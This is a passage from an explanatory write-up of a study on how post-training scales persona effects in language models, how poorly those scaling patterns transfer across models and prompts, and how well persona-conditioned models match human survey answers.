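where *x* is the effect in the base model and *g* is one multiplier for all attributes. They call this shared scaling. A richer prediction uses a separate multiplier, *g*ₐᵦ, for each attribute *a* and type of question *b*. There were three types of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements), so this gives 171 multipliers. The researchers fitted both versions to 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, using

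*Q*² = 1 − Σ*w*(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ*wy*²,

where *y* is the actual effect and the weights *w* keep any category from dominating. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect at all scores 0.

With shared scaling alone, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.79, so effects in the trained model were fairly predictable from those in its base model. Separate multipliers helped most in OLMo-3, where they added 3.1 percentage points and reduced the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 log-odds. The improvement in accuracy was statistically reliable only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and modest even there. Training strengthened the effect in 157 of OLMo-3's 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types.

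### Predictable but not portable

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the multipliers carry over by using those from one pair to predict the effects of training in another, which gave 42 transfers among the seven pairs. They scaled the borrowed multipliers up or down together to fit the new pair, keeping the proportions between attributes. They compared these predictions with shared scaling, which assumes that training changes every attribute by the same factor. The borrowed multipliers predicted worse in 40 of the 42 transfers, and significantly worse in 29.

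Adding a second adjustable number that let the borrowed differences shrink towards a common multiplier removed the significant losses, but the median improvement over shared scaling was then only 0.03 points. Most of the benefit came from adjusting to the new model, and almost none from the borrowed pattern.

The losses were also small, with a median of about 2 points, because every prediction started from the new pair's own base model. Prediction is harder without a base model. When Zhou and colleagues predicted one trained model's persona effects directly from another's, using a single multiplier, the median *Q*² was 0.47, meaning that one model's effects accounted for roughly half of the variation in the other's.

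Changing the prompt can cause similar problems within one pair. The table shows how much better fitting new multipliers works than reusing the old ones, in percentage points of *Q*².

| Pair | After rewording the prompt | After changing only its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 3.63 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-3 | 3.91 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.57 | 0.94 |
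| Tülu 3 | 3.32 | 0.87 |

After rewording, refitting did better than reuse in all six pairs, and every difference was statistically significant. With new examples, only the difference for OLMo-3 was significant. Reuse also worked well when the persona's country changed, so not every change of setting requires new measurements.

A developer with a single finished model would care more about whether old measurements hold under a new system prompt. In five of six trained models, effects measured under the original prompt predicted those under the reworded one with a *Q*² between 0.69 and 0.81. In Qwen3, *Q*² was 0.28, but scaling all the effects by one common factor raised it to 0.81, so the new wording had mostly changed how strongly Qwen3 responded to personas in general.

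Comparing two patterns by eye, or by an ordinary similarity score, would not reveal the problem. The old and new multipliers had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, but these similarities fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the multipliers' shared average was subtracted. For example, if training multiplies the effect of religion by 1.1 and that of risk tolerance by 0.9 in one model, and swaps those multipliers in another, the two patterns have a similarity of 0.98. If both attributes start with equal effects, predicting one model's effects from the other's pattern gives about four times the squared error of using a multiplier of 1 for both attributes, even after the best overall adjustment.

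Findings about ordinary personas can therefore transfer poorly between models too. A finding about villains may fail in another model for the same reason as one about sleep quality, and replacing the villains with milder characters would not solve that problem. Zhou and colleagues tested no villains, so their results don't show which kind of persona transfers better. They also measured only choices between two answers, not tone.

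A few attributes with large effects could have dominated the results, as villains can in a small panel. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing the six most influential attributes, which were mostly values and attitudes. They did this for the separate multipliers but not for the 42 transfers. OLMo-3's improvement fell from 3.1 to 2.4 points and remained significant. Qwen2.5's fell only from 1.2 to 1.1 points but was no longer distinguishable from zero.

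Adding context made a much larger difference. When the researchers placed a trait inside a full profile of an invented person, its effect in the base models fell to between 2% and 10% of what it was alone. A trait that matters in a one-line persona may therefore have little effect in a long system prompt. The profiles were up to several thousand tokens long, and the experiment can't separate the influence of length from that of the other facts.

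### Strong responses and human answers

A model that responds strongly to personas isn't necessarily good at simulating people. Zhou and colleagues compared base and trained versions of several models with American survey data. In six of eight comparisons, the version whose answers changed more between groups matched the human answers less well. In all six, that was the trained version, so training could have affected both how much the answers changed and how well they matched.

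Much of the mismatch came from overconfidence. If 60% of a group agree with a statement and the model gives agreement a probability of 95%, the model correctly predicts that most people agree but overstates how many. Making each model's probabilities less extreme by a single factor, fitted to human data, removed nearly all the extra mismatch from choosing the more responsive version.

Such a correction cannot change which of two groups is more likely to agree. On a separate set of survey questions, the models got the direction of group differences right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents showed the same direction 95% of the time. A researcher could therefore shrink the group differences in a caricatured population to a realistic size and still have many of them in the wrong direction.
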